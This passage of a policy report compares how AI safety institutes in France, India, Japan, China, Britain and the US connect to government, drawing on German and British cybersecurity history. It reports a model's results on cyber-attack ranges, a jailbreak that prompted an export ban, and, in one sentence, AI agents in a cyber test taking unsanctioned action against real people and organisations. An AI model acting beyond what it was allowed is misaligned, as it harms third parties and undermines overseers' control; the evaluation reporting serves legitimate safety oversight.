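The think tank interface (formerly Stiftung Neue Verantwortung) has mapped Germany's public cybersecurity bodies since 2018. The first edition, Tabea Breternitz and Sven Herpig's *Zuständigkeiten und Aufgaben in der deutschen Cyber-Sicherheitspolitik* (2018), has 50 entries. The eleventh, Herpig and Dutke's *Germany's Cybersecurity Architecture* (2023), has 83 at federal level alone. The interior ministry published a separate list in 2020.

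| Date | Source | Entries | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2018 | Breternitz and Herpig | 50 | Mostly federal, with some planned bodies and state-level groups |
| April 2019 | Herpig and Bredenbrock | 56 | As in 2018 |
| November 2020 | Interior ministry | 20 | Federal |
| October 2023 | Herpig and Dutke | 83 | Federal |
| 2025 | interface map that the Bundesrechnungshof cites | 77 | Federal |

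The 2025 audit sets the ministry's 20 bodies beside interface's 77, but different compilers produced the two lists, so they don't show that the number almost quadrupled in five years. Interface had already counted 56 the year before the ministry counted 20. Interface's own figures also need to be read with care. Its 2018 list includes a document, the catalogue of IT security rules, and its 2023 edition includes a research programme. The new entries in 2023 included the labour ministry and the German Aerospace Center, both much older than the lists. That edition also lists eight units and networks separately beneath the BSI.

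Some of the growth is real. Herpig (2023) told parliament in *Stellungnahme für den Deutschen Bundestag, Ausschuss für Digitales* that the system had grown steadily and strongly since 2011. New bodies in that period include an office that develops technology for the security services and an agency that funds cyber research. In 2025 the government added a digital ministry and a National Security Council. The total now depends mostly on which bodies are included. interface's *New Chatbot for German Cybersecurity Policy* gives a figure of more than 300, including international bodies.

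All these figures measure fragmentation but are a poor guide to duplication. For example, the 2023 list includes both the finance ministry and the armed forces' universities, which do very different jobs. A case from the Bundesrechnungshof shows duplication more clearly. Certain energy companies must prove their IT security to the BSI every two years and to the network regulator BNetzA every three. The two agencies store data on the same companies in uncoordinated formats, so exchanging it takes extra work. These companies would benefit from a shared database, but not from removing fifty names from the map.

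The auditors asked the government to analyse how the existing bodies work together before it creates others, and to run stress tests like those in banking on the whole system, but they did not propose a target number of bodies. The ministries did not respond to these basic recommendations. In an entry in parliament's lobby register, *Aktive Cyberabwehr im Gesetz zur Stärkung der Cybersicherheit* (2026), interface still names fragmented responsibility as a central structural problem.

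### What carries over to AI

The comparison between the NCSC and Germany's Cyber Defence Centre is not quite fair, so it doesn't establish that merging agencies works and that meetings don't. The NCSC's nearest German equivalent is the BSI, which has its own technical staff and incident response team. The Cyber Defence Centre was an extra layer on top. Germany's rules on separating police from intelligence would also make it difficult to house a centre like the NCSC in an intelligence agency, as Britain did.

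Better coordination would not have solved some of the German problems. The BSI thought it needed 112 posts to check the security of the whole federal administration. It had received about 20, and three people were in place to carry out the broad checks. This matters for AI because governments tend to give new tasks to existing agencies, as Germany has done by giving the BSI a part in its new AI institute. A larger mandate alone will not help an agency that can't fill its present posts find AI specialists.

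Both histories fit the earlier point that an extra body saves effort only when it replaces existing contacts. British companies had fewer offices to consult because CERT-UK and MI5's cyber team had moved into the NCSC. In Germany, every agency carried on as before and also attended a meeting. A government planning an AI safety institute could test this by naming the guidance, reports and contact points that will disappear when the institute opens. If the government can't name any, the institute won't simplify anything, though it may still be worth having for its new work.

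The lesson of the 2023 exercise applies almost unchanged to AI safety institutes. The German centre delivered its warning to the right place, but the crisis team left it out because the interface lacked a duty to respond. An AI safety institute could easily face the same problem, since it too would depend on others to act. An exercise with an invented finding would expose the gap at little cost, and the institute could run one before testing any models.

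The comparison with cybersecurity is limited because AI safety institutes may get much less practice at coordination. The NCSC handles 600 to 700 incidents a year, nearly two a day, so its staff soon learn which contacts respond and which procedures fail. An AI safety institute may have only a few serious findings in a year, and most will concern harm that has not happened yet, so a faulty link to another agency could go unnoticed for a long time. Exercises are therefore more important for an AI institute than for a cyber agency. Success is also harder to measure, because the institute cannot count the victims it has helped, as a cyber agency can.

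Britain's rule of building on existing expertise is also hard to apply to AI. When GCHQ took on the NCSC, it had been working on protecting information since 1919. Governments have no comparable experience with frontier models, because most of the people who know these models best work for the developers. Secondments like the NCSC's could help, but a developer's employee who tests a rival's unreleased model has a much greater conflict of interest than a bank's security expert who discusses a new computer virus.

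The NCSC and an AI safety institute differ most in where they get their information. GCHQ can detect many attacks itself, and by 2019 more than 4,000 organisations had joined the NCSC's information-sharing partnership. Companies under attack also have a reason to call the NCSC, because it can help them. If one company stops cooperating, the NCSC loses very little. An AI safety institute needs pre-release access from a handful of developers, who can usually release their models without its help. Leaving enforcement to regulators, as the NCSC does, might make those developers more willing to cooperate, but a single refusal could still leave the institute unable to test one of the world's most capable models before release.

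## What does an institute assembled from existing agencies look like?

France, India and Japan have federated AI safety institutes, or something close to them. Existing agencies and research centres work under a shared name but keep their own staff, budgets and legal powers. Germany's institute began in a similar way, around two agencies. Britain, by contrast, built its cybersecurity centre by moving teams out of other organisations.

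The three institutes differ greatly in how much central organisation they have. The French institute has no legal existence apart from its members. The Indian one is supposed to have a hub that distributes work and money, and the Japanese one has a secretariat of about 30 people.

### France: four members and no new legal entity

France inaugurated its National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) on 31 January 2025, a few days before it hosted an international AI summit in Paris. As Wählisch notes, it did so without creating a separate legal entity. LNE (2025), one of the members, names the four bodies that make up the institute:

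- ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency
- Inria, the national research institute for computer science
- LNE itself, the national laboratory for measurement and testing
- PEReN, a government office whose data scientists help regulators examine online platforms.

The mission of France's INESIA is to bring together specialists who were already working in the field, according to Campus France's *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs*. The government's dossier, *Comité interministériel de l’Intelligence artificielle* (2025), presents the institute as a way to build trust in AI.

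The members bring a lot of experience. LNE has worked on measuring AI for more than 15 years and, by its own count, has carried out over 1,500 evaluations of systems for language, images and robotics. A new institute would need a long time to match that. But those evaluations cover many kinds of AI, and a laboratory that can measure a translation program's error rate doesn't necessarily know how to test whether a frontier model would help someone build a weapon.

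INESIA has no legal personality, so it can't hire people or sign contracts in its own name. Its members employ the people who do its work, so a budget cut at Inria is also a cut at INESIA. This arrangement makes the institute cheap to start, but it also makes its cost hard to work out. Dealings with developers are more complicated too, because a company that grants pre-release access will want a confidentiality agreement, and one of the members or another part of the state has to sign it. The company will then ask whether the other three members may see the results, and it may hesitate to share them with PEReN, which works for regulators.

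The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, which serves the prime minister, leads INESIA. ANSSI is part of the General Secretariat, while the other three members answer to ministries. INESIA can't overrule any of them, because it has no authority apart from theirs. A dispute between members would presumably go to the General Secretariat and, if serious enough, to the prime minister.

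That route makes sense for questions such as whether to keep a software flaw secret, which senior security officials often decide. It works less well for scientific disputes. If LNE's measurements suggest that a model is harmless and Inria's researchers think it is dangerous, an official in the prime minister's service can choose which view to publish but can't tell which is right. Publishing both assessments, or asking a partner abroad to repeat the test, would probably be more useful than an official's ruling.

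### India: the spokes came before the hub

India's AI safety institute is part of the IndiaAI Mission, a spending programme the government launched in March 2024. One part of the Mission funds work on "safe and trusted" AI, and the minister for electronics and IT, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the institute within it at the end of January 2025. IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) describes a hub-and-spoke model, in which universities, research centres and companies join the hub and take up projects. The Mission had already selected eight projects by then, so project work was under way before the institute opened.

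IndiaAI invited more partners in May 2025 and later extended the deadline by a month, to 9 July. Almost any Indian organisation with AI expertise and suitable equipment could apply, including universities, companies, start-ups, trusts and government agencies. Each could submit one proposal, and IndiaAI encouraged joint ones.

A successful applicant sets up a "cell" of the institute on its own premises. The hub gives the cell its tasks, based mainly on the partner's expertise and the areas proposed in its application, and can change them as needs change. The money comes as a grant-in-aid, a payment for a stated purpose on conditions the government sets. A partner that ignores its tasks can lose the grant, so the cells depend on the hub more than INESIA's members depend on INESIA. But the partner remains a university or a company with its own management and other work, and the hub can't order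 its researchers to set that work aside for an urgent test.

The call lists broad duties for the hub: research on Indian tools and benchmarks, guidelines and frameworks suited to India, training, and preparation for future AI systems. AI Spectrum India's *India selects five nationwide projects to strengthen safe and trusted AI* describes more specific projects. IIT Kharagpur, an elite technical university, is building a detector for faked voices. IIT Mandi is working with a state forensic service on faked videos and forged signatures. Digital Futures Lab and Karya are studying gender bias in language models for farming, and a company and a university are developing Anvil, a tool that probes language models for security weaknesses.

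This work is useful in a country where many people will first encounter AI through farming advice or fraudulent phone calls. It is very different from testing unreleased frontier models for dangerous abilities, although a tool such as Anvil could help with that. The choice looks deliberate, since the Mission wants safety approaches relevant to the developing world.

Tech Observer puts the Mission's budget at ₹10,371.92 crore, about 104 billion rupees, over five years. Most of this is for work largely unrelated to the institute, such as computing power, student fellowships and AI applications for ministries.

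It is unclear whether the hub exists. The call of May 2025 described the institute as already established. That November, the electronics and IT ministry (MeitY) published its *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025). A government summary from February 2026, PIB's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), lists the institute among the bodies that the guidelines recommend setting up. In March, the government magazine New India Samachar (2026) wrote about it as a working organisation. In July, a minister told parliament that the government was still establishing it, as the news agency ANI reported in *India Approves 58 AI Centres of Excellence, 543 Data Labs* (2026).

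Hindustan Times' opinion piece *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026) appeared on 1 October 2026. Six days later the Mission's chief operating officer, Sudeep Shrivastava, said that 13 projects were in place and that more would follow once the institute was formally constituted, according to Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026). So twenty months after the announcement, India had funded projects under the institute's name but had not formally constituted it.

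The lack of a hub does little harm to a single project, such as IIT Kharagpur's detector, but it matters for work that depends on several projects. Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, which is a partner in one of the deepfake projects, complained at the same event as Shrivastava that India had not produced a single AI safety benchmark. Benchmarks are part of the institute's mandate. A good one needs somebody to decide what it should measure, collect material from several teams and persuade others to use it, and grants for separate tools don't pay for that work.

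Even after the hub opens, a separate AI Governance Group will coordinate India's national AI policy, with support from an expert committee and the institute, according to BABL AI's *India Releases Landmark AI Governance Guidelines Emphasizing Safety, Accountability, and Inclusion*. That division keeps the institute out of arguments between ministries. But a worrying result from a university cell would have to pass through both the hub and the Governance Group before a ministry acted on it, unless the government sets up a faster route.

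### Japan: a secretariat for twelve ministries

Japan launched its institute on 14 February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a public agency under the economy ministry and the Digital Agency, according to the EU-Japan Centre's *Launch of AI Safety Institute*. The government's Integrated Innovation Strategy of 2024 made the institute the country's central institution for AI safety, and the cabinet promised to strengthen it in the AI plan adopted in December 2025.

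Slides from the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) show two levels of control. A council led by the Cabinet Office sets the government's AI safety policy, and a steering committee under the institute's director decides on projects. The secretariat in the IPA does the daily work and reports to the council. Membership grew from ten ministries and agencies in December 2024, according to the institute's slides from that month, to twelve by 2026, including those for defence, health, farming and transport. Five research and technical organisations also take part, including the IPA and RIKEN, Japan's large natural science institute.

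The director, Akiko Murakami, is also a senior executive at the insurance group Sompo. This arrangement brings in business experience, but it also means the steering committee's chair has another employer.

The institute has formal partnership agreements with the five organisations, which do joint research with it and advise it but also keep their own research programmes. The Japan AI Safety Institute (2025) published a list of their AI safety projects, sorted by the organisation that runs each one. For example, RIKEN studies how attacks on AI models work, and the National Institute of Informatics is automating red teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses). The secretariat has also written a guide to red teaming. The two red teaming projects overlap but aren't duplicates, because the first develops a technique and the second advises companies on how to organise the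 work. A public list lets anyone check easily for real duplication, and any government with several AI research centres could publish one without founding an institute.

Guidance is the secretariat's main product. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) describes how it developed in three steps:

1. One guide sets out what a company should examine in an AI system. The edition of March 2025 added systems that handle images and other media as well as text.
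2. The red-teaming guide explains how to carry out an attack. The secretariat tried the method on a prototype and added the detailed procedures and reports from that trial.
3. Companies still found it difficult to turn the guides into test questions. In September 2025 the secretariat therefore released free software with test data, which companies can adapt to their own needs.

About ten companies then joined a task force to suggest improvements to the software. The institute has also published guides to data quality, AI incidents and the job of a company's chief AI officer. More than 30 organisations belong to its working groups on robotics, healthcare, data quality and conformity assessment (checking whether a product meets a standard).

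Much of this is ordinary good AI management and has little to do with frontier models. The range is intentional, because the institute defines AI safety to include fairness, privacy, security and transparency. It may also reflect who sits on the council, since all twelve ministries can use a guide to data quality but only a few can use a test of whether a model can help make a pathogen.

The same report acknowledges the drawbacks of this structure. It calls the institute a "virtual organization" whose many members work under different rules for handling information. These differences, together with several layers of governance, make it difficult for the institute to respond flexibly and promptly. The institute also struggles to recruit, partly because the state is limited in what it can offer civil servants. In March 2026 it had about 30 staff, some of them part-time. It estimated that the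 American institute and the EU AI Office had about 60 each, and the British institute about 200.

The government has responded by building up the centre. Its December 2025 plan promised to roughly double the staff immediately. The institute now plans to set up its own AI testing facilities and use them to study the misuse of frontier models. The secretariat has changed accordingly. In March 2026 it had six teams, including one for frameworks and one for standards. By July it had three, covering strategy, evaluation and research, and security.

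### One face abroad: China's network

China's institute, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), is a federation of existing institutions that started in February 2025 on the sidelines of the Paris summit (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025, *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*). Tsinghua University names eight founders, including itself, Peking University, two large AI laboratories and two research centres that, Singer and colleagues' account suggests, bring in the government's industrial side. The Chinese name means "network" rather than "association", according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*

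CnAISDA's main job is to engage with foreign counterparts. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* quotes the institute's description of itself as "representing China in dialogue and collaboration" with institutes elsewhere. CnAISDA doesn't test models. Several of its members do so separately, but Singer and colleagues found that the quality of those tests was sometimes unclear. Because the institute was assembled from existing organizations, the government didn't have to choose one of them as the national champion.

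CnAISDA's public role is clearer than its relationship to the Chinese government. Singer and colleagues consider it credible that the government supports CnAISDA but could not establish the exact relationship. A foreign institute can therefore learn a great deal from CnAISDA's experts without knowing whether they can commit the Chinese state to anything. Business Standard reports that the Chinese and US presidents themselves agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI safety and incidents.

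### Speed, cost, testing and a voice abroad

| | France | India | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | January 2025 | Announced January 2025, not formally constituted by October 2026 | February 2024 |
| **Centre** | No legal entity, led from the prime minister's services | Planned hub in the IndiaAI Mission | Secretariat of about 30 in the IPA |
| **Who does the work** | Four public bodies | Partners with grants | Secretariat and five partner organisations |
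| **Testing** | Members' own laboratories and methods | Tools against deepfakes, bias and security flaws | Guides, free software and joint exercises, with frontier tests planned |
| **International network** | Member | Not a member | Member |

The French and Japanese institutes show that a government can open a federated institute quickly. India's experience suggests that this speed comes from using existing resources and doesn't extend to new parts of the institute. The Indian projects began at once because the universities already had researchers and laboratories, but deciding the hub's status has taken more than a year and a half.

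Staff counts understate how much labour an institute of this kind uses. Japan's count of 30, against Britain's 200, leaves out the researchers at RIKEN and the other partners, as well as the officials from twelve ministries who prepare for meetings and comment on drafts. A fair comparison would add up the hours that everyone spends on the institute's work. INESIA would need this calculation most, because other organisations employ everyone who does its work.

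None of the three matches the British institute in testing frontier models. Japan comes closest to having a documented testing record. It took part in the international network's joint exercises, including one on testing models in different languages. In October 2025 it also signed a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic, a much looser arrangement than permission to test a particular model before release. France may have the better laboratories for some purposes, because ANSSI has expertise in how attackers work and LNE in measurement. But to test a frontier model thoroughly, their staff would have to work as one team for weeks at a time, and both agencies also need them for other jobs.

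Creating a federated institute does little by itself to strengthen a country's voice abroad. France joined the international network two months before it created INESIA. India is still not a member, even though the network met there in February 2026 alongside the AI summit that India hosted. Shrivastava wants India to help shape the world's AI safety rules instead of leaving them to the United States and China. Vatsa's complaint about benchmarks is relevant here, because a country that brings its own tests to a technical meeting gives the others something to discuss. According to the status report, Japan's guides and software are likewise expected to make the country's position more concrete in talks with foreign institutes.

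### No turf war, but who owns the result?

The political case for federation is that nobody has to lose anything. ANSSI and LNE kept their teams, whereas MI5 had to give one up for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The French agencies' specialists also remain available for other work. For example, an ANSSI specialist who studies an AI model's attack code can help a hospital under attack the same day. If the experiment fails, the government can end it without dismissing anyone.

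Federation avoids disputes over territory by letting each agency keep its existing responsibilities, but this means that a company that dealt with four French agencies before INESIA can still expect to deal with four, unless they agree that one will speak for all. The members may also have only postponed their disputes. It is easy to cooperate on a guide to data quality, but harder when a result makes one member look negligent or obliges another to spend money.

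Suppose one of these institutes tested the unreleased model from the earlier example, which can find and exploit unknown software flaws. France would be in the best position to repair the flaws, because its cybersecurity agency is a member of the institute and may have helped with the test. In Japan, the National Cybersecurity Office sits on the council, but a partner's report may have to comply with several sets of confidentiality rules before reaching it. In India, the discovery might come from a university cell whose contract covers deepfakes, and its researchers would have to work out for themselves whom to call.

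If every member of an institute has to approve a warning, adding members makes delay much more likely. Suppose each member is ready on time in 95% of cases, independently of the others. All four members of INESIA would be ready about 81% of the time (0.95⁴), while all seventeen ministries, agencies and research organisations in Japan's structure would be ready about 42% of the time (0.95¹⁷). Neither government has said that it requires unanimous approval, and doing so would be unwise. But the calculation shows why a group of agencies that are each usually on time can still be late, and why Germany's Cyber Defence Centre, with its ten members, was poorly suited to managing a crisis.

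Sending the warning also doesn't settle who has to defend it. If the developer disputes the result, someone must explain the method, answer the company's experts and decide whether to test again. LNE might regard the finding as INESIA's, but INESIA has no staff of its own to defend it. An Indian university might consider its duty done once it has delivered its report under the grant.

Japan's AI Guidelines for Business show that shared work can have a clear owner. Two ministries publish the guidelines, and the institute and the economy ministry together run the expert group that keeps them up to date. Companies can cite the ministries by name, and everyone knows who drafted the text and who is responsible for it. A federated institute could handle dangerous findings the same way. For each type of finding, it could name one member in advance, such as ANSSI for software flaws, and give that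 member the right to send a warning before the others have commented.

Japan's plan to do its own testing goes further, because the secretariat would then have its own results. The plan fits the pattern Provan and Kenis describe, in which they expect networks to move towards a stronger centre over time. It also brings back the rivalry that federation was meant to avoid. A secretariat with 60 people and its own test facilities will compete with RIKEN and the other partners for the same scarce specialists, and it may eventually produce a finding that one of its twelve ministries does not want published.

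## How do the British and American institutes connect to the rest of government?

Britain and the United States each placed a single institute with its own testers inside a larger government body, a simpler structure than France, India or Japan chose. The British AI Security Institute belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The American centre belongs to NIST, the standards and measurement agency within the Department of Commerce. Neither can fine a company or block a release, so both need other officials to act on their results. In 2026 the British institute appears to have had far more success than the American one in getting officials to act.

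### Britain: money, staff and contacts

Britain spends several times as much on its institute as the United States does. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, puts the American centre's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July article on an AI policy news site, puts the American figure at about $15 million because it includes half of a two-year loan, and the British budget at almost six times that. Both comparisons imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million a year, or roughly £60 million to £70 million at $1.30 to the pound. The £100 million that Araujo and colleagues reported in 2024 as the institute's funding until 2030 would last less than two years at that rate.

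The British institute has more than three times the American centre's staff, according to Transformer. This fits the Japanese institute's estimate of about 200 people in London and 60 in Washington. When the British institute opened, the government promised it priority access to the country's new AI supercomputers.

The British institute works with the NCSC, GCHQ's cybersecurity centre, and contributes to the work of regulators. Some of its other links to the rest of government depend on individuals. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, also advises the prime minister on AI, and in September 2025 a former chief AI officer of GCHQ became its interim director. Personal links let a worrying result reach the prime minister's office quickly, without passing through several committees, but they are fragile, since Leung's successor would not necessarily advise the prime minister.

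### What the institute found out about Mythos

The institute's best-known work of 2026 was its testing of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, and governments wanted somebody other than the company to check how dangerous it was. According to *That Mythos moment*, by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, the institute was well placed to do this because it had early access to the model and had tested the cyber skills of AI models since 2023, so it could compare Mythos with earlier systems.

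One set of tests used capture-the-flag exercises, in which models must find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden "flag". According to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

Such exercises test one skill at a time, whereas a real attack strings many steps together. The institute had therefore built simulated networks, known as cyber ranges. One imitates a company's network and requires 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to complete takeover, which the institute estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos failed on a second range,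 designed around industrial control systems, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network, so the failure is only weak evidence that it can't attack industrial equipment.

The simulated networks in these tests had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded only that Mythos could attack small, poorly protected company networks once somebody had given it access to them. It could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system.

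The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reported in May that a later version of Mythos Preview completed the company attack in 6 of 10 attempts and also cleared the industrial range. The rise from three successes to six is weak evidence of improvement by itself. If both versions had the same success rate of about 45%, a gap at least that large would appear in about a quarter of such comparisons. Success on the industrial range is stronger evidence, because the earlier version had failed there. The AI Security Institute now needs harder tests, since a range that the best models can complete no longer distinguishes well between them. It plans ranges with active defenders and monitoring.

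The institute referred organisations to the NCSC's existing advice and Cyber Essentials scheme instead of writing its own security handbook to go with the findings. The two bodies also published a joint article for people who defend networks. Because the institute measured what the model could do and left it to the NCSC to tell the public how to respond, companies got new information without having to deal with another source of security advice.

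### A hub by design or by demand?

The British government designed part of this role in its 2023 plans, which called for the institute to share what it learned. Other bodies had reason to consult the institute about Mythos because it had the model, three years of comparable results and people who could interpret them. A plan to share information would not have created that demand by itself. The government's most important design decision was probably to pay for those things before it needed them.

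In Provan and Kenis's terms, testing gave the institute the standing that a lead organisation needs. A new institute that starts with a coordinating mandate and few testers would have to earn that standing while coordinating.

There is less evidence of the British institute's influence than of its skill. Transformer points out that OpenAI's published documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable, a related model, list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none from the American centre. That is a good sign that developers take the British findings seriously. But developers choose what to publish, and the American centre may have reported problems that are too sensitive to disclose. Transformer gives no example of a British minister or regulator changing a decision because of the institute's results.

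Britain also had an easier task because its government did not have to decide whether to take an American company's model off the market. The institute therefore never had to defend its advice against the wishes of powerful ministers. The institute's position may become less comfortable after it disclosed in July 2026 that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

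### America: a contact point inside a standards agency

The American institute was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and part of its purpose changed. Days earlier, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) had reported that the new name would keep the word "safety" and that a draft announcement gave the institute largely the same responsibilities. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators.

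His department still kept much of the technical work. CAISI would agree on voluntary tests with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It would also be industry's "primary point of contact" in the federal government for testing commercial AI. Writing for an advocacy group, MacKenzie welcomed the change in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* as a continuation of the institute's core mission.

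CAISI's other tasks show the political redirection more clearly. It was to assess the AI systems of America's adversaries, look for hidden backdoors in them, and represent the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. Reflecting these priorities, the model assessments that NIST lists from after the renaming concern Chinese models: several from DeepSeek, two from Z.ai and one from Moonshot AI. In 2024, by contrast, the institute and its British counterpart published a joint pre-release test of an American model.

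In the autumn of 2026, the administration renamed the centre again, from CAISI to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The federal government had begun to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", though some experts find the new term more aspirational than accurate (Terrill, 2026, *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*). The mission given in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats that of 2025 almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

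CAISI is formally linked to other agencies through the TRAINS Taskforce, which brings together officials who work on AI and national security. The Taskforce has a role in the testing agreements that CAISI signed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. The agreements cover evaluations before release and other research, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* reports that developers may hand over versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. Evaluators from across the government may take part through the Taskforce and give feedback.

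In principle, this is a sensible hub. A developer negotiates once, with CAISI, and specialists on weapons or cyberattacks from other departments join the same test, so the developer would not need separate arrangements with each agency. But the Taskforce only lets its members contribute to a test and does not oblige them to act on the result.

NIST gives the centre several advantages as a host:

- It writes guidelines and helps industry develop voluntary standards, so a test method that works at CAISI can reach the people who set standards.
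- It has expertise in measurement. One CAISI-era report deals with the statistical validity of evaluations, and a draft from late 2026 covers how to measure the extra ability that AI gives its users.
- It has no need to punish companies, which makes it easier for developers to share information.

CAISI also has an agreement with the General Services Administration, the federal purchasing agency, to support evaluations when the government buys AI. This may be its most practical connection, because a purchasing agency can turn down a product without any new law.

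NIST, which hosts CAISI, also does some AI testing itself. In July 2026 it introduced a programme called AI Technology Evaluation, which will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). The programme's work overlaps with CAISI's.

NIST is weak on funding, pay and political influence. Researchers who join AI companies straight from their doctorates often earn twice the pay cap for most federal employees, and senior researchers earn at least five times that cap, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*. CAISI has still attracted respected specialists, including Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, but it has had more trouble keeping directors. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four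 days after he started. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Stanciuc, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, 21 July 2026).

### Two months that bypassed the hub

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It put three bodies in charge of dealing with powerful new models: the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers signals intelligence, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). They had 60 days to complete two tasks.

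The agencies first had to develop a classified procedure for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models. The NSA's director would use it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to such models for up to 30 days. That period would end when the developer released the model to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, possibly well before the public release. The government would help choose these partners. Under the order's explicit terms, none of this was to be read as a mandatory licence.

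The order does not mention CAISI. The three lead agencies have to consult the commerce secretary, acting through the director of NIST, but the order doesn't name NIST among those who advise the NSA's director on which models to designate. So a month after CAISI had signed agreements to test models for national security risks, the president gave the main cyber assessment to other agencies. It could make sense for CAISI to run unclassified tests and the NSA classified ones, but both would examine the cyber capabilities of the same models, and the order doesn't specify how they should combine their results.

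Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's two most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and its public version, Claude Fable 5. Export controls normally restrict which goods and technologies foreigners may receive. The measure, which the Brennan Center (2026) describes as a chaotic ban on foreigners' use of Fable 5, led to the withdrawal of both models. Amazon's report of a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, apparently prompted the decision. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because it followed no formal test or agreed threshold of danger.

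CAISI was close to the decision but had little effect on it. Transformer reports that Fall received a briefing on the model's abilities and that his office seems to have tested it days before it went offline. The decision came out of a struggle among people with access to the president, including his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and his former AI adviser, David Sacks. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic on the Monday after the ban, but it was Wiles and Bessent who pressed the Commerce Department to work with the company on restoring access. 张 writes in *特朗普新任命的“AI沙皇”辞职，白宫AI战略再生变数* that the department lifted the ban at the end of June, once Lutnick was satisfied with Anthropic's safety plan. Both models were available again on 1 July.

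Meanwhile, on 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that, under government pressure, it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited group that the government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI's objection that such a process should not become "the long-term default". The company cooperated anyway, and the government later approved a wider release. CAISI again played only a peripheral role.

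In July the White House presented Gold Eagle, a clearing house meant to coordinate the repair of software flaws. 张 notes that CNBC's list of the agencies involved includes the Commerce Department but not CAISI. CAISI is part of that department, so the omission is only limited evidence that it was excluded. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that when Fall left the same month, NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. Raman therefore leads both CAISI and the agency that the executive order requires others to consult. This gives CAISI's testers a more direct route to the framework, but Raman also has the rest of NIST to run.

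### Is it a licensing system?

Critics on both sides of American politics say that the government has created a licensing system without admitting it. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the centre-right Foundation for American Innovation, made this argument on 26 June, citing the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6. In August, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the progressive Center for American Progress, called the framework voluntary "in name only". In October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, in the national security law publication Lawfare, also described the system as de facto licensing.

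GPT-5.6 is the better example of this, because OpenAI held the model back before its general release at the government's request. The government acted against Fable after its release, under a different law and before the voluntary framework existed. The two cases are also connected, because a developer that receives a request like OpenAI's knows what happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier and may reasonably conclude that refusing is dangerous.

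An ordinary licence would in some ways be easier on developers, because a licensing authority normally publishes its conditions, gives reasons for a refusal and allows an appeal. In June 2026 developers faced a similar power to stop a release, but did not know which results would trigger it or who would decide. CAISI was still officially industry's primary point of contact, but a developer with a powerful new model now also had to consider the NSA, the Treasury, CISA, the commerce secretary and the White House staff.

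Much of the new system is still secret. On 3 August the White House announced that it had finalised the framework, but it did not publish the document, the measures used in the tests or the starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It had still not released the framework by 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). In November The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that the administration was refusing to release information about it. Hiding the test questions makes sense because attackers could learn from them and developers could train their models on them, but those reasons don't apply to the list of responsible agencies or the procedure for disputing a result.

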